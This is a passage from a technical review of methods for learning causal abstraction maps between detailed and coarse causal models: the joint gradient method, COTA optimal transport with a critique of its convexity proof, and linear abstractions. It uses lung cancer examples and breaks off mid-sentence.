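- Interventional superresolution information loss starts from a high-level intervention, carries it out in the low-level model, and compares at the high level. The lung cancer experiment above used this one.
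- Interventional superresolution consistency starts from a high-level intervention and compares at the low level.

Suppose the second laboratory's cancer variable had only one possible value. The usual error would be zero under both interventions, since everybody gets that value by either route. Translating the value back down spreads probability evenly, which gives cancer a probability of 0.5. The true rates are 0.20 under do(S = 0) and 0.50 under do(S = 1), so the information loss is 0.3 under the first intervention and 0 under the second, where the true rate happens to match the even spread. Zennaro and colleagues warn that an even spread may make no physical sense.

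For any given map, the information loss is at least as large as the usual consistency error, but the same map need not minimise both. In one experiment, a map and a high-level mechanism were learned together, once for each measure. The most consistent solution matched the health index almost perfectly, with probabilities of 0.607 and 0.600 at the two levels for non-smokers and 0.797 at both for smokers. The high-level answer was then fed back into the detailed model to predict car accidents. The detailed model alone gave 0.679 for non-smokers and 0.766 for smokers. The most consistent solution gave 0.256 and 0.341. The solution with the least information loss gave 0.427 and 0.680, which is much closer, though still poor for non-smokers.

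So the right measure depends on how the answer will be used. If people will read it off the high-level model, the usual error is enough. If the high-level model will replace one part of a larger low-level computation, it is better to minimise the information loss. Neither measure penalises dropping a variable, because both compare only the variables that the map treats as relevant. In the smoking example, leaving out tar adds nothing to any of the four errors.

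### Constraints against degenerate maps

A map can also lose information when the high-level model is fixed and has enough values to preserve it. Suppose the map sends both smokers and non-smokers to S′ = 0 and keeps the cancer code. Both low-level interventions now correspond to do(S′ = 0), for which the high-level cancer rate is 0.20. The error is 0 under do(S = 0) and 0.3 under do(S = 1), so the average is 0.15, half that of each of the three wrong maps in the table. A learner that can't find the right code can therefore lower its loss by ignoring smoking.

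Requiring the map to be surjective, meaning that it covers every high-level value, rules this out because nothing maps to S′ = 1 here. Surjectivity does not ensure consistency, though. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) note in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* that Rischel's definition accepts any surjective map, however badly it fits causally, so the definition needs an accompanying error measure.

The joint gradient method uses a penalty to encourage surjectivity, because a gradient method can't impose it directly on a map whose entries are probabilities. For each high-level value, the method takes the largest probability with which any low-level state maps to that value and subtracts it from 1. The penalty is the sum of these differences. The map that ignores smoking has a penalty of 1, because nothing goes to S′ = 1. A map that sends everybody to S′ = 0 or S′ = 1 with equal probability also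 has a penalty of 1, so the penalty also discourages maps that split probability between values. Without it, Zennaro and colleagues got a lower abstraction error but a worse map. The penalty is a weak safeguard for large models, though. If a group has 10,000 joint values and only one of them, which almost never occurs, maps to 1, the map is surjective but still nearly constant.

For linear maps, surjectivity means that no row of the matrix is a linear combination of the others. This doesn't prevent collapse, because multiplying the whole matrix by 0.0001 keeps the map surjective but shrinks every high-level variable towards zero. A stronger condition is that the rows are orthonormal, so each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. The unit length fixes the scale, and the right angles stop two high-level variables from being near copies of each other. The rotations in distributed alignment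 search satisfy this condition automatically. It matters most when the learner also fits the high-level model, because the map and the model could otherwise shrink together until the error vanished.

An orthonormality constraint can also exclude the correct map. For total cholesterol, the map's row is (1, 1), which has length √2. A learner with the constraint can't produce this map unless someone first divides the high-level variable by √2. Averages and changes of units have the same problem. If the high-level model already exists and its units are meaningful, it is safer to leave the scale unconstrained and check afterwards that no high-level variable has collapsed.

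## Learn the value maps jointly when both models are known

In the codebook problem, the laboratories had both models and the variable map, and lacked only the value maps. In 2023, Zennaro and colleagues published the first method for this kind of problem, the joint gradient method. It is worth using only when there are too many maps to try one by one, which happens sooner than one might expect.

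### Counting the maps

If every variable has finitely many values, we can write a value map as a matrix of zeros and ones. It has a column for each joint value of the low-level group and a row for each high-level value. Each column contains a single 1, in the row of the value it maps to. If one yes-or-no variable maps to another, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) keeps yes and no the same, and the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps them. The map is surjective if every row contains at least one 1.

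Interventional distributions are matrices too. In the tar example, the low-level matrix μ for the effect of smoking on cancer has the column (0.8, 0.2) for do(S = 0) and the column (0.5, 0.5) for do(S = 1). Each column lists the probabilities of no cancer and cancer. If ν is the corresponding high-level matrix, the square commutes when

α_C μ = ν α_S.

The left side is the low-level route, and the right side is the high-level route.

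The number of surjective maps from M values to N values is N! times the number of ways to split the M values into N non-empty sets. There are 14 maps from four values to two, as in the earlier tar example (all 16 maps except the two constant ones). When four values map onto three, exactly two must share a target. There are six such pairs, and six ways to assign the resulting three sets to the three targets, so there are 36 maps. The same method gives 6 maps from three values to two, and 2 from two values to two.

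The total number of candidates is the product of the counts for each high-level variable. One test scenario from Zennaro and colleagues has 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 candidates, and another has 36 × 6 × 2 = 432. Their battery problem has only two high-level variables but about 1.6 × 10²⁰ candidates, which would take about 5,000 years to check at a billion per second.

### Why the squares have to be solved together

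Suppose the second laboratory also records tar, T′, under a lost code, and its model has the same probabilities as the first laboratory's. We now have three squares to close, one each for the effects of smoking on tar, tar on cancer, and smoking on cancer. Each of the three value maps appears in two squares, so changing the tar map to improve one square also affects the other.

The smoking-tar square alone doesn't determine the smoking and tar codes. Smokers have tar with probability 0.8 and non-smokers with probability 0.2, so reversing both codes gives the same probabilities. The tar-cancer square closes only if tar and cancer both kept their codes. With the tar code known, the smoking-tar square determines the smoking code.

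Zennaro and colleagues compare three ways to handle this:

- The independent variant solves every square separately, which produces two versions of each value map here. To combine them, it looks up each low-level value in both versions and keeps the target with the largest entry. If one version keeps the tar code and the other reverses it, the combined map may send both tar values to the same target.
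- The sequential variant solves the squares in random order and freezes each map once it has learned it. If it starts with smoking and tar, it may reverse both codes. No cancer code can then bring the difference in the tar-cancer square below 0.3. If it starts with tar and cancer, it can get everything right.
- The joint variant has one matrix per high-level variable and adjusts all of them at once, using the errors from all the squares.

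### The algorithm

Gradient descent can't search over zeros and ones directly, because there is nothing between them to move through. The joint method therefore lets each low-level value map to several high-level values with some probability, and pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1. It works as follows:

1. Give each high-level variable a weight matrix W of the same shape as its value map, filled with random real numbers.
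2. Turn each column into probabilities with a softmax. The entry in row i and column j becomes exp(W_ij / temperature), divided by the sum of the same expression over all rows of column j.
3. For every square, multiply the matrices along both routes and calculate the Jensen-Shannon distance between the results. The error is the largest distance over all squares and interventions.
4. Calculate the surjectivity penalty, which adds up 1 minus the largest entry of each row. The loss is λ × error + penalty, where λ is a constant.
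5. Change all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat from step 2.
6. Do all of this from several random starting points, keep the result with the lowest error, and round its entries to 0 or 1.

In their synthetic experiments, Zennaro and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, λ = 10, 500 passes and ten starting points. With λ = 10, leaving one high-level value completely unused increases the loss as much as raising the error by 0.1. So the penalty doesn't rule out a collapse, and the learner will still ignore a value if that lowers the error by more than 0.1.

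The temperature controls how close the probabilities are to 0 and 1. If a column has weights 1 and 0, the softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27 at temperature 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at temperature 0.1. A low temperature gives nearly definite maps but makes wrong choices harder to undo. In this example, a small change in either weight moves the probabilities about 430 times less at temperature 0.1 than at 1, and about 5 million times less at 0.05. Zennaro and colleagues found that learning suffered at 0.05 and below, probably because the loss was no longer smooth enough for gradient descent to explore. They also suspect that a low λ hurts, because the penalty then outweighs the error.

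### New maps with no error

Allowing probabilities makes the search possible, but it also adds maps that fit perfectly and are wrong. The original codebook problem, without tar at the high level, already has some. Each row of this table gives the probability with which a map assigns code 1 to each low-level value:

| Map | S=0 | S=1 | C=0 | C=1 | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right map | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
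| Random codes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 2 |
| Mostly reversed | 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The map with random codes assigns them regardless of the patient. Under both interventions, the high-level route gives C′ = 1 a probability of 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.35. The low-level route also gives 0.35, because the map assigns that code at random to 35% of patients. Minimizing the error alone would not move the learner off this map, because its error is already zero. Adding the penalty can, because the penalty falls steadily from 2 to 0 along a path of zero-error maps that ends at the right one.

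The penalty also falls in the opposite direction, toward the mostly reversed map. With λ = 10, any small change to that map raises the loss, so gradient descent gets stuck there. Rounding then turns it into the map that reverses both codes, and with that map the cancer rates differ by 0.3 under each intervention.

This is why the method needs several starting points. It is also a reason to round each result before choosing among them, because the mostly reversed map and the right map both have zero error before rounding.

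### Results on four scenarios

Zennaro and colleagues tested the three variants on four small lung cancer problems. In each, they tried every surjective map and treated the one with the smallest worst-case error as the truth. (Their distances use natural logarithms, which makes them about 17% smaller than distances in bits.)

| Scenario | What the high level simplifies | Possible maps | Smallest error |
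|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Drops tar | 4 | 0 |
| Collapsing | Merges environment and smoking | 56 | 0.13 |
| Extended | Merges some levels of smoking and of tar | 432 | 0 |
| V-structure | Drops genetics; merges coughing and fatigue | 56 | 0.21 |

The extended scenario has an exact solution because the values that the map merges have identical effects. For example, its two heaviest smoking levels give the same distribution of tar. The smoking levels have different frequencies in the two models, but this doesn't affect the error because "do nothing" isn't on the list of interventions. In the collapsing scenario, the error is 0.13 because 5% of non-smokers have tar in the detailed model and none do in the coarse one.

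In the v-structure scenario, smoking lowers the cancer rate from 0.64 to 0.32 in the detailed model but raises it from 0.10 to 0.34 in the coarse model. The "true" map, the one with the smallest error, therefore translates smokers into non-smokers. This map solves the optimisation problem, but nobody who knew what the variables meant would use it.

Zennaro and colleagues repeated the experiments ten times. Their averages over the four scenarios, with the spread, are:

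| Variant | Distance from true map | Sum of errors | Surjectivity penalty | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.85 ± 0.64 | 0.24 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.11 | 8.12 ± 0.20 |
| Sequential | 1.45 ± 1.55 | 0.28 ± 0.09 | 0.03 ± 0.07 | 7.10 ± 0.41 |
| Independent | 3.25 ± 2.06 | 0.50 ± 0.31 | 0.40 ± 0.37 | 3.74 ± 0.05 |

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the learned and true matrices. Sending one low-level value to the wrong target changes two entries, so it adds 2. On average, the joint variant got roughly one value wrong in every two or three runs, while the independent variant got one or two wrong per run. The independent variant's high surjectivity penalty probably comes from how it combines conflicting versions of a map. The run times have no stated unit, and the independent variant's time assumes that all the squares run in parallel.

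The joint variant's advantage over the sequential variant is less certain, because their errors are similar and the spreads are wide. The clearest evidence comes from the extended scenario, where all three variants reached a low loss but the joint one ended significantly closer to the true map than the other two. This fits Zennaro and colleagues' explanation that the other two discard information that the squares share.

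Most of the joint variant's remaining mistakes seem to come from the v-structure scenario. In a separate experiment with the same settings, its average distance on that scenario was 3.00. If that is typical, the other three scenarios average about 0.13. The v-structure runs also had errors of about 0.28 in two of the three squares, although a map with a worst error of 0.21 exists. The method evidently got stuck in local optima, even with ten starting points on a problem with 56 candidates.

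Zennaro and colleagues used the same scenario to test weighting. When they put 80% of the weight on the effect of smoking on cancer, the error in that square fell from 0.28 to 0.25. This drop is smaller than the spread between runs, which was 0.05 to 0.07, so it is weak evidence that weights help.

### Removing the surjectivity penalty

The v-structure scenario also shows what happens without the penalty:

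| Version | Distance from true map | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|
| With penalty | 3.00 ± 1.34 | 0.72 ± 0.08 |
| Without penalty | 5.00 ± 2.41 | 0.68 ± 0.15 |

In one matrix learned without the penalty, no smoking value mapped to S′ = 0. The version without the penalty was worse, even though its error was lower.

The test is a little circular, since the true map is by definition the best surjective one, and a map that leaves a value unused can't match it. I don't think this matters much, because a map that never produces S′ = 0 is useless to somebody who wants to know what happens to non-smokers. The drop in error is well within the spread, though. Even with the penalty, about one run in twelve of the joint variant left a high-level value unused (an average of 0.08 across the four scenarios).

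### When the method is worth using

All four synthetic problems are small enough to solve by trying every map, which is how Zennaro and colleagues knew the right answers. Exhaustive search is the better method at this size because it always finds the optimum. The joint gradient method is meant for larger problems, where nobody can check how far its answer is from the best one. The synthetic results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well it works on those problems, and the local optima in the v-structure scenario suggest it may do poorly on them.

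Larger problems are also hard to write down because a value map needs a column for every joint value of its low-level group. A group of ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 columns. Combinations that never occur don't affect the error, so their learned entries are arbitrary. Continuous variables have to be divided into bins first, and finer bins mean more columns. Someone also has to choose which squares to include. Zennaro and colleagues chose them by hand, leaving out effects that run against the causal order and interventions that repeat what another square already tests.

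The most restrictive requirement is complete knowledge of both models, because every μ and ν enters the loss as an exact matrix. For the battery problem, Zennaro and colleagues had to estimate these matrices from 64 samples at the high level and 239 at the low level. The algorithm then treated the estimated frequencies as the true probabilities, so it could not distinguish a real disagreement between the models from sampling noise.

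## Learn the map from samples by optimal transport

COTA (causal optimal transport of abstractions) uses samples from both levels under every intervention on the list, instead of the exact models that the joint gradient method needs. It still needs both causal graphs and ω. Felekis and colleagues present it as the first method to learn an abstraction map from observational and interventional data without complete models. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost.

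### Maps and plans

In 1781, Gaspard Monge studied how to move earth from one place to another with the least work. For probability distributions, a function c(x, x′) defines the cost of moving one unit of probability from state x to state x′. A Monge map moves all the probability at each x to a single x′. Of the maps that produce the required distribution, the optimal one has the lowest total cost.

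An exact abstraction map moves probability in the same way. Under do(S = 1), dropping tar combines the probabilities of four groups of patients into two totals of 0.50. With samples, the totals from the two models rarely match exactly. Suppose each laboratory makes 100 people smoke. The first finds 18 people with neither tar nor cancer, 32 with only tar, 2 with only cancer and 48 with both. The second finds 47 with cancer and 53 without. No combination of the first laboratory's groups has 47 members, so no Monge map exists.

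The problem comes from the unequal numbers of states. Four groups of fixed sizes have to fill two groups of other fixed sizes, whereas two samples of 100 distinct values could always be paired one to one. In 1942, Leonid Kantorovich allowed the probability at one state to be split between several targets. His solution is a transport plan, a table P with a column for each low-level state and a row for each high-level state. Each column must add up to the probability of its low-level state, and each row to that of its high-level state. At least one such plan always exists, because the product of the two distributions meets these conditions.

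The costs form a table C of the same shape, called the cost matrix. The total cost of a plan is the sum of C_ij × P_ij over all entries. In the example, let the cost be 0 if the diagnosis stays the same and 1 if it changes. The lowest-cost plans move 3 of the 50 people with cancer to C′ = 0, for a total cost of 0.03. There are many such plans. For example, we could move the two people without tar and one with it, or three people with tar.

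Entropic regularisation settles ties of this kind. It subtracts ε times the plan's entropy from the total cost, which leaves exactly one best plan. Entropy is higher when the plan spreads probability more evenly. For a very small ε, the best plan takes about 6% of each of the two groups with cancer. For a very large ε, it approaches the product of the two distributions, in which everybody gets C′ = 1 with probability 0.47 regardless of their diagnosis. The entropy term also makes the problem much faster to solve, using Sinkhorn's algorithm. The algorithm starts with a table of the values exp(−C_ij/ε) and alternately rescales its rows and columns until their totals match the two distributions.

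Dividing each column of a plan by its total gives a stochastic abstraction map, which assigns each low-level state a distribution over high-level states. With a very small ε, somebody with tar and cancer is mapped to C′ = 1 with probability 0.94 and to C′ = 0 with probability 0.06. Felekis and colleagues use these probabilities to represent uncertainty about the abstraction. In this example, the 6% comes entirely from sampling noise in the second laboratory's data.

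Every plan converted in this way reproduces the high-level distribution exactly. Even the product plan, which ignores the diagnosis, has zero abstraction error for the intervention it belongs to. So if we fit one intervention at a time, we can't use the error to identify the right plan, and the choice depends on the cost and the entropy.

### A cost built from the intervention map

A good cost is hard to define when a low-level state has three values, a high-level state has two, and their codes may be unrelated. COTA takes its cost from ω. A state is compatible with an intervention if it has the values that the intervention sets, and every state is compatible with doing nothing. The cost of moving x to x′ is

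c(x, x′) = number of interventions − number of pairs (ι, ω(ι)) where x is compatible with ι and x′ with ω(ι).

Suppose the list contains doing nothing, do(S = 0) and do(S = 1), with the natural ω. The state (S = 0, T = 1, C = 0) is compatible with doing nothing and with do(S = 0). Its costs are:

| High-level state | Compatible pairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| S′=0, C′=0 | 2 | 1 |
| S′=0, C′=1 | 2 | 1 |
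| S′=1, C′=0 | 1 | 2 |
| S′=1, C′=1 | 1 | 2 |

The cost favours keeping the smoking code, but it contains no information about cancer. This has a serious consequence. Under do(S = 1), everybody has S = 1 at the low level and S′ = 1 at the high level, so every possible move costs 1 and all plans are equally cheap. The entropy term then selects the product plan. In the observational plan, the cost matches smokers with smokers, and the entropy term again spreads their diagnoses at random. If both laboratories have the exact distributions, and the entropy term is small but not zero, the resulting map gives C′ = 1 with these probabilities:

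| Low-level patient | Natural map | Map from the ω-based cost |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker without cancer | 0 | 0.2 |
| Non-smoker with cancer | 1 | 0.2 |
| Smoker without cancer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Smoker with cancer | 1 | 0.5 |

Both maps have zero error under all three interventions, but the map from the ω-based cost keeps only the smoking status and samples a new diagnosis from the high-level model. It resembles the random codes that could trap the joint gradient method. That method discourages such maps with a surjectivity penalty, whereas COTA's entropy term rewards them. With this list of interventions, COTA can't recover the cancer code in the codebook problem, although a search through four maps can.

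Additional interventions on smoking and tar don't help, because the cost still doesn't depend on cancer. They can even make the random map look better than the natural one. Suppose ω pairs do(S = 0, T = 1) with do(S′ = 0). The natural map gives a cancer rate of 0.60, while the high-level model gives 0.20. The random map also gives 0.20, because its output doesn't depend on tar or cancer.

If the cancer code is known, the simplest remedy is to include it in the cost by adding the pairs do(C = 0) with do(C′ = 0) and do(C = 1) with do(C′ = 1). Nobody has to carry out these interventions, since the cost depends only on the pairing. The cost can't supply the code if it is unknown.

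### Tying the plans together

Solving a separate transport problem for each intervention ignores the fact that all the low-level distributions come from one SCM, as do all the high-level ones. COTA uses the graphs to connect them through the truncated factorisation. To predict the distribution under an intervention, we keep only the states that are compatible with it and divide each one's probability by

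∏ P(b_i | direct causes of B_i),

where the product runs over the variables B_i that the intervention sets and b_i are their new values.

The earlier calculation for smokers with tar and cancer, which gave 0.48 under do(S = 1), was one such division. Dividing 0.48 by P(T = 1 | S = 1) = 0.8 gives 0.60 under do(S = 1, T = 1). The divisor can differ between states. To get from the observational distribution to do(T = 1), we divide by 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for non-smokers. Felekis and colleagues therefore use a vector of divisors, with one entry for each state.

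This calculation links two interventions only if one extends the other. Doing nothing, do(S = 1) and do(S = 1, T = 1) form a chain, in which each intervention keeps the settings of the previous one and adds more. In contrast, do(S = 0) and do(S = 1) belong to different chains. COTA finds all the maximal chains, meaning those that no further intervention on the list can lengthen, and solves one joint problem for each. For a chain with plans P₁, P₂ and so on, it minimises the sum of

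κ⟨C, P_n⟩ + λ D(P_n, P_n+1) − μ H(P_n)

over the plans in the chain, leaving out the middle term for the last plan. The first term is the transport cost, and H is the entropy. D compares the distribution that the truncated factorisation predicts from one plan with the distribution in the next plan, at both levels. The weights are non-negative, and the weights on the cost, the entropy and the two levels' comparisons add up to 1.

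The middle term, D, can't affect which set of plans is best. Every plan must have the column and row totals found in the data. D compares only these totals, and the divisors also depend only on them, so D has the same value for every permitted set of plans. If the optimiser enforces the totals, COTA gives the same answer as solving for each plan independently with the same balance between cost and entropy.

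The term could still be useful for testing the graph before fitting a map. An unrecorded common cause such as stress makes the prediction wrong even in large samples, so a value of D too large to be explained by sampling noise is a reason to reconsider the graph.

Felekis and colleagues also describe a simplified version, Approximate COTA, which compares plans entry by entry. To compare the observational plan with the do(S = 1) plan, it divides the observational plan's entries for smokers at both levels by 0.5 and checks the results against the entries of the do(S = 1) plan. Two plans can have the right totals and still differ in their entries, so this version does connect them. It favours plans that translate a given patient in the same way under both interventions, as a single τ must. But the random map also passes this test.

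### The convexity theorem

Felekis and colleagues state that COTA's objective is jointly convex in the plans of a chain, and strictly convex if μ > 0. Joint convexity means a mixture of two sets of plans never has a worse value than the same mixture of their values. A search therefore can't get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the global one, as it could with the joint gradient method, where this was the main weakness. Strict convexity also ensures each chain has only one best set of plans.

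The proof has two gaps, both present in the 2023 preprint by Felekis and colleagues and in the version published in 2024. First, it leaves out the divisors, although they depend on the plan. Suppose one candidate plan gives smokers a probability of 0.5 and all of them have cancer, while another gives smokers a probability of 0.1 and none of them have cancer. Dividing by the share of smokers gives cancer rates of 1 and 0. An equal mixture of the two plans has a rate of 0.25/0.30 = 0.83. If the rate in the interventional data is 0, the squared differences are 1 and 0 for the two plans and 0.69 for the mixture, which is more than their average of 0.5.

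The other gap is that the proof assumes every Bregman divergence is jointly convex, and some are not. The theorem allows D to be any of these divergences, which measure how far a convex function lies above its tangent. The Itakura-Saito distance, p/q − log(p/q) − 1, is a counterexample. For p = 0.1, it is 0.43 at q = 0.3 and 1.31 at q = 0.9. If it were jointly convex, its value at the midpoint, q = 0.6, would be no higher than their average of 0.87, but it is 0.96. This doesn't affect the experiments, which use the Frobenius norm and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, because both are jointly convex.

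The theorem is still true, because the fixed totals make D constant. The remaining objective is a linear cost minus an entropy term, which is strictly convex for μ > 0. But a constant D also makes the causal term irrelevant. The gap about the divisors would matter in a variant that let the totals depart from noisy data, where a causal term could also be most useful. In Approximate COTA, the totals fix the divisors, so the objective is convex whenever the chosen divergence is jointly convex.

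Even a unique optimal plan can be a poor one, as with the random map above, which comes from the unique solution for its cost. Felekis and colleagues themselves call for more theory on when the estimated maps exist and are unique.

### From several plans to one map

COTA has to combine its plans into a single τ. It can average the plans and convert the result into a map, or convert each plan into a map and average the maps. For each state, averaging the plans gives more weight to the interventions under which that state is more common. Suppose the observational plan translates a smoker with tar and cancer into C′ = 1 with probability 0.9, and the do(S = 1) plan does so with probability 0.6. Such patients have probability 0.24 in the observational distribution and 0.48 under do(S = 1). Averaging the plans gives a combined probability of (0.24 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.6)/0.72 = 0.70 for C′ = 1, and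 averaging the maps gives 0.75.

The plan for do(S = 0) contains no smokers, so it doesn't define a translation for them. The plans can still be averaged, but averaging maps requires a rule for supplying the missing translation. That may be why the two versions have similar Jensen-Shannon errors in the smoking experiment below (0.010 and 0.013) but very different Wasserstein errors (0.011 and 0.171). With either average, the combined map can have a positive error on each intervention even though every separate plan fits exactly.

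### Experiments on smoking and LUCAS

Felekis and colleagues test maps by holding out one pair of interventional distributions, learning τ from the others, and measuring its error on the held-out pair. The smoking experiment uses the same graphs as the tar example, and its interventions set smoking, alone or together with tar. LUCAS is a larger simulated model with eight low-level variables, including anxiety, peer pressure, smoking and allergy, and three high-level ones: environment, genetics and lung cancer.

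For comparison, they fit independent plans without the causal or entropy terms. Another baseline averages all the distributions at each level and fits one plan between the two averages. They run every method with the ω-based cost and with a Hamming cost, which counts the positions where two states differ. The table gives the mean and spread of the Jensen-Shannon error over 50 repetitions. The COTA rows use the Frobenius norm for D.

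| Method | Smoking, ω-based cost | Smoking, Hamming | LUCAS, ω-based cost | LUCAS, Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COTA, averaged plans | 0.010 ± 0.005 | 0.087 ± 0.007 | 0.287 ± 0.014 | 0.287 ± 0.014 |
| COTA, averaged maps | 0.013 ± 0.021 | 0.169 ± 0.005 | 0.263 ± 0.005 | 0.263 ± 0.006 |
| Independent, averaged plans | 0.013 ± 0.002 | 0.093 ± 0.004 | 0.306 ± 0.009 | 0.387 ± 0.002 |
| Independent, averaged maps | 0.023 ± 0.022 | 0.169 ± 0.022 | 0.294 ± 0.008 | 0.350 ± 0.005 |
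| One plan between averages | 0.233 ± 0.142 | 0.323 ± 0.074 | 0.294 ± 0.047 | 0.414 ± 0.040 |

In the smoking experiment, the choice of cost function affects the error far more than the causal term does. Replacing the ω-based cost with the Hamming cost raises COTA's error from 0.010 to 0.087. Replacing COTA with independent plans raises it only to 0.013, a difference smaller than the spread of COTA's error.

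The low error doesn't show that the map translates patients correctly. None of these interventions sets cancer, so the ω-based cost doesn't depend on it, and the random map would score well on every held-out pair. The Hamming cost can depend on cancer, based on how it lines up states of different lengths. Part of its higher error may therefore come from preserving the patient's diagnosis, since setting tar directly makes the natural map inconsistent with the high-level model. Anyone who uses COTA should check whether the learned map gives patients with and without cancer different probabilities of C′ = 1.

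The tuning also favours COTA in the comparison with independent plans. Felekis and colleagues choose κ, λ and μ with a grid search over 100 combinations for the lowest abstraction error, and they describe no separate validation data. COTA's score is then the best of 100 attempts, whereas the independent plans have a single fixed setting with no entropy. This difference could easily produce an advantage of 0.003. With enough interventions, it would be fairer to hold out one pair for the final test and choose the weights by leaving out each of the remaining pairs in turn.

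In a finer grid of 1,000 combinations, the best weights were κ = 0.81, λ = 0.17 and μ = 0.02, and values of λ near zero gave high errors. Felekis and colleagues take this as evidence that the causal term helps. But when the totals are exact, the term is constant, so λ only changes how much weight is left for the cost and the entropy. The pattern may instead arise because the optimiser doesn't satisfy the totals exactly.

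Approximate COTA gives better evidence for connecting the plans, because its causal term isn't constant. When it averages plans, its error on LUCAS with the ω-based cost is 0.258, compared with 0.287 for full COTA. In the smoking experiment with the Hamming cost, the error falls from 0.087 to 0.036 when the method measures the difference between plans with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but rises to 0.125 with the Frobenius norm. These results come from the same kind of grid search, so they are promising but not conclusive.

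On LUCAS, COTA's error is the same with either cost, even though the cost makes a large difference to independent plans. The grid search may have selected weights that make the cost almost irrelevant. All the errors are large. COTA's is about the same as the average Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.270 produced by reversing the smoking code in the codebook problem. COTA beats the other transport methods on LUCAS, but its map is still far from an exact abstraction.

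### Few interventions and many states

A second version of the smoking experiment has only two interventions, do(T = 0) and do(T = 1). When COTA averages maps in this version, the Hamming cost gives an error of 0.229, compared with 0.249 for the ω-based cost. Felekis and colleagues explain that two interventions leave the ω-based cost almost uniform. The Hamming cost also does better on the battery data, with an error of 0.220 compared with 0.379.

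The choice of ω may also contribute to the result in the smoking experiment. ω pairs interventions that set tar with high-level interventions that set cancer, so the ω-based cost favors a map that translates tar into cancer. That map fits the interventions, but the observational rates of tar and cancer generally differ. Averaging the maps from independent plans with the Hamming cost also gives 0.229, so COTA has no advantage on this measure.

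Adding interventions helps only if they distinguish the states that the map needs to separate. Ten interventions on smoking and tar would still leave the cancer code out of the cost. Writing down the cost matrix before collecting data is useful because it shows which high-level states have identical costs. COTA can't use its cost to choose between those states.

The number of states limits COTA as well. Felekis and colleagues estimate that the time per chain grows as D³ log D, where D is the number of states at whichever level has more, or as D² with the faster entropic algorithms. But D, like the number of columns in a value map, doubles with every added yes-or-no variable. With 20 such variables at the low level and five at the high level, each plan has 2²⁰ × 2⁵ entries, or about 34 million. Most of the low-level states would never appear in a sample of realistic size, so the data would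 give no direct information about how to translate them.

Later work uses transport for related purposes. In the DiRoCA paper, Felekis and colleagues cite COTA as the example of learning τ by transport across several interventions, but their own method uses Wasserstein distances to define the noise distributions a map must be robust to. *PLOT* (2026) applies optimal transport to causal abstraction in neural networks, where researchers can intervene on the internal variables directly.

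## Learn a linear map from paired samples

A linear map makes each high-level variable a weighted sum of low-level variables, so learning the map means finding the weights. With 20 low-level and five high-level continuous variables, there are 100 weights, whereas each COTA plan for the same numbers of yes-or-no variables has about 34 million entries. The theory is also much more complete for linear maps. Massidda and colleagues worked out exactly when a linear map between two linear models is an abstraction, and used the result to build Abs-LiNGAM, which learns the map and both models from observational data.

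### The linear setting

In a linear SCM, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise term. In matrix form,

X = WᵀX + E,

where the entry of W in row i and column j is the coefficient of X_i in the equation for X_j. The high-level model has the same form, Y = MᵀY + U. The abstraction map is

τ(x) = Tᵀx,

where T has a row for each low-level variable and a column for each high-level one. A low-level variable is relevant to Y_j if its entry in column j isn't zero. For total cholesterol, the relevant variables are LDL and HDL, each with weight 1.

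Massidda and colleagues require the two routes to agree case by case, as in the stricter error of Beckers and colleagues, and use a function γ to translate low-level noise into high-level noise. The case-by-case requirement suits paired samples, where both levels describe the same unit. Massidda and colleagues also assume that neither model has hidden common causes and that no two effects cancel exactly.

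Their definition allows every intervention that fixes values, but their proofs only need interventions that set all of a high-level variable's relevant variables or none of them, and that set no dropped variables. The results below hold for these interventions. The definition can't be taken literally, because then no high-level variable could combine two low-level ones. For example, suppose Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and somebody sets only X₁ to 0. Y₁ can still take any value, so their rule for ω pairs this intervention with doing nothing, although it changes the distribution of Y₁.

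### Separate groups in causal order

A high-level model with both LDL and total cholesterol could treat LDL as a cause of the total, with a coefficient of 1 and HDL as the noise. It would then correctly predict the effect of setting LDL, but not the effect of setting the total. In this model, setting the total must leave LDL unchanged, because changing an effect doesn't change its cause. Yet the only way to force the total to a given value, whatever the noise, is to fix both LDL and HDL.

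By the same argument, two high-level variables can't share a low-level one. The high-level graph has no loops, so at least one of the two doesn't cause the other. Setting that variable fixes the shared low-level variable and so disturbs the other high-level variable, which should have stayed as it was. The relevant low-level variables therefore form separate groups, and every linear abstraction of this kind is constructive. Beckers and Halpern had conjectured that something similar holds more generally.

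In addition, either every variable in Y₁'s group must have a path into Y₂'s group that avoids all other relevant variables, or none can. If Y₁ affects Y₂, then changing any one variable in Y₁'s group, with the rest of the group fixed, changes Y₁ and must therefore change Y₂. Massidda and colleagues give a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ in which Y₁ depends on both X₁ and X₂, and Y₂ depends on X₃. With X₂ fixed, changing X₁ changes Y₁ but not X₃, so Y₂ stays the same. This is true whatever the coefficients are, so the graph alone is enough to reject the map.

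Dropped variables contribute noise, so the block of a high-level variable consists of its relevant variables and any dropped variables that influence them without going through another relevant variable. If a dropped variable such as stress influences two groups in this way, the two high-level noise terms share a component, and the high-level model has a hidden common cause. If we assume there are no hidden common causes, the blocks don't overlap either.

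We can therefore list the low-level variables block by block in the high-level causal order, with every arrow pointing forwards. An arrow from one block to another must start at a relevant variable, because a dropped variable at its start would belong to both blocks. The arrow then creates a path between two groups, and so a high-level arrow in the same direction. Since no high-level arrow points backwards, no low-level arrow between blocks does either. Variables outside every block don't influence any relevant variable, so we can put them at the end of the list, and removing them doesn't affect the abstraction.

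### The coefficient condition

Order isn't enough, since the numbers have to match too. Let W(i, j) be the table of coefficients from block i to block j, with a row for each variable in block i. Let t_i contain the weights that Y_i gives to the variables in its block, with zeros for dropped variables. Finally, let

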